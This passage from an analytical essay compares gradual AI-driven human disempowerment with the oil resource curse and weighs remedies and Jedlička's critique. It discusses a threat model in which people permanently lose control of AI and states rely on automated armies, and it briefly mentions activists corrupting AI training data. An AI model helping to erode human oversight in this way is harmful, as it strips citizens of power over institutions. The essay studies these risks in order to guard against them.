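### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which rely largely on income from natural resources such as oil. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off its opponents, so citizens have less reason and less power to demand a say in government.

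Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that in data from 1960 to 2006, no authoritarian country with a high oil and gas income successfully became a democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy, though the relationship varies between regions. Ross also describes a field experiment in Indonesia that provides some evidence for the mechanism. A treatment based on taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, while one based on windfalls did not.

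Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the finding that reliance on oil makes countries less democratic. They argued that lasting differences between countries could explain both the reliance on oil and the lack of democracy. When they followed countries over time, in data going back to 1800, they found no general resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of those with the most oil per person. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, which let governments keep profits that foreign companies had taken.

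If they are right, it matters a great deal who keeps the profits from AI. A government that can't capture those profits is more like an oil state before 1970, which still had to raise money in other ways. Its citizens may keep some influence over it, but the AI companies could become powerful enough to make that influence less useful.

Smith and Waldner think in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil harms democracy mainly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite being major oil producers, and that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They also argue that the small Gulf monarchies bias the comparison because they are the ones that survived.

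Even if the resource curse is real, the evidence for it is stronger in dictatorships than in democracies. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it contributes to their collapse in poorer countries. In the United States, Brazil and Argentina, windfalls helped elected local officials stay in office. Resource money may mainly protect whoever already holds power. If so, a country with strong democratic institutions before AI revenue arrives has a better chance of keeping them, as Norway did with oil.

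The comparison with oil may also understate the danger from AI, because oil can't do a soldier's job. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue but fell in 1979, after oil workers went on strike and the army declared itself neutral. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would not be vulnerable to either.

A government may also provide for people who have no power over it. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI tokens, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services. But citizens there have little say in government, so their material comfort alone wouldn't refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

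### Remedies that expire

*Position* argues that governments must pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Whether this remedy is ruled out therefore depends on timing. Once the incentive is gone, the tax might still work if it were passed, but its supporters could no longer get it passed.

Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene now. Their proposals differ in how much they depend on institutions that answer to people:

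| Proposal | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and politics | Researchers can do much of this alone, but somebody has to act on the results |
| Require human oversight of important decisions and limit what AI may do or own | Legislatures and courts that still answer to people |
| Tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation | A government that keeps choosing to collect the money and pay it out |
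| Make democratic processes faster and more representative | Officials willing to share power |
| Build AI delegates that represent individuals faithfully | Developers who serve the user, and institutions that listen to the delegates |
| Promote norms in favour of human control | A culture that people still shape |
| Study how to keep whole societies, as well as single AI systems, serving people | Funding, and later the institutions that would apply the results |

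Oversight rules and taxes are the most direct remedies, but also the most vulnerable to the problem they address. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that limiting AI means giving up some of its benefits. Countries that did not limit AI would gain an advantage, so the remedies may require international agreement.

The drawback of acting early is that the evidence that a law is needed will be weakest when the law is easiest to pass. One response is to legislate now for conditions that may never arise. For example, a tax on AI revenue could start at a very low rate and rise automatically if wages' share of national income fell below some level. If wages held up, the tax would cost little. A later government could still repeal it, but people would be defending an existing right instead of asking for a new one.

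### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. He finds that Kulveit and colleagues' argument and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to further losses. They leave out opposing feedback, in which a loss provokes people to reverse it. He therefore considers both arguments technologically deterministic.

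Jedlička thinks people respond to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. Workers who wrongly blame AI for layoffs may still organise against it. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, in conflict with people who have lost jobs or independence. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States, and China's government can control deployment more tightly.

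His term "social singularity" means a break in society caused by people expecting transformative AI, possibly before it exists. It happens when their reaction becomes strong enough to change how they develop, use or govern AI. Predicting disempowerment could then alarm people enough to prevent it.

This is a good objection to treating the scenario as a forecast. It weakens the argument less, because the argument is about what could happen without an effective response. Kulveit and colleagues propose several responses, and a successful backlash would be one way to bring them about. Jedlička also concedes that governments may suppress revolts and emerge stronger, that society may follow the gradual path for a long time before any unrest, and that people could still lose control of AI permanently.

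### Opposition without bargaining power

Jedlička's historical examples don't settle whether opposition would work. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. British workers later won the vote and the legal right to form unions, but by then factories needed millions of them. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, which worked because the studios still needed scripts.

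Withholding money can substitute for a strike. According to *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025), organisers of the 2024 uprising urged Bangladeshis abroad to stop sending money home, and the prime minister soon fled. It is hard to say how much the appeal contributed. In any case, migrants earn that money by working, so if AI took their jobs, they would lose this form of pressure too.

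Votes are a more promising source of power. Pensioners can't threaten to stop working, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. A population without jobs might protect itself by voting too. But most workers expect to be pensioners one day and have parents who already are, so pensioners have allies whose labour the state needs. Their example shows that one group can do without bargaining power at work, but it is weaker evidence that a whole society can. Elections also depend on officials, police and soldiers who accept the result. While people hold those jobs, a government that ignores an election risks disobedience. Keeping people in them may therefore do more to preserve democracy than protecting the same number of jobs elsewhere.

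The outcome depends on how fast opposition grows relative to how fast its power declines. Suppose a protective law passes once the share of people demanding it, multiplied by the fraction of their current bargaining power they still have, reaches 25 per cent. Demand starts at 10 per cent and grows by 40 per cent a year until everyone shares it. If bargaining power falls by 15 per cent a year, the law can pass between about 5.3 and 8.5 years from now. If it falls by 25 per cent a year, the product never exceeds 14 per cent, and the law never passes even though everyone eventually wants it.

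Nobody knows how fast AI is displacing workers. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first estimated in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. This may be an early sign of lost bargaining power, though higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring could explain part of the fall. Most employers still need people, and fewer than a quarter of American firms were using AI in the 2026 Census data.

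Opposition to AI is easier to find. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and about one in ten were more excited. Jedlička also cites hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Governments have responded mainly to the danger of accidents and misuse. The EU's powers over AI models and the voluntary White House accord do little to keep a state dependent on its citizens.

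These facts fit both accounts. Kulveit and colleagues would also expect people to protest and win concessions now, while employers and governments still need them. A better test would compare disputes in occupations where AI can already do much of the work with disputes in similar occupations where it can't. If equally determined workers won much less in the first group, that would support the fear that opposition becomes less effective as people are needed less. But it wouldn't show whether those workers could still win through elections.
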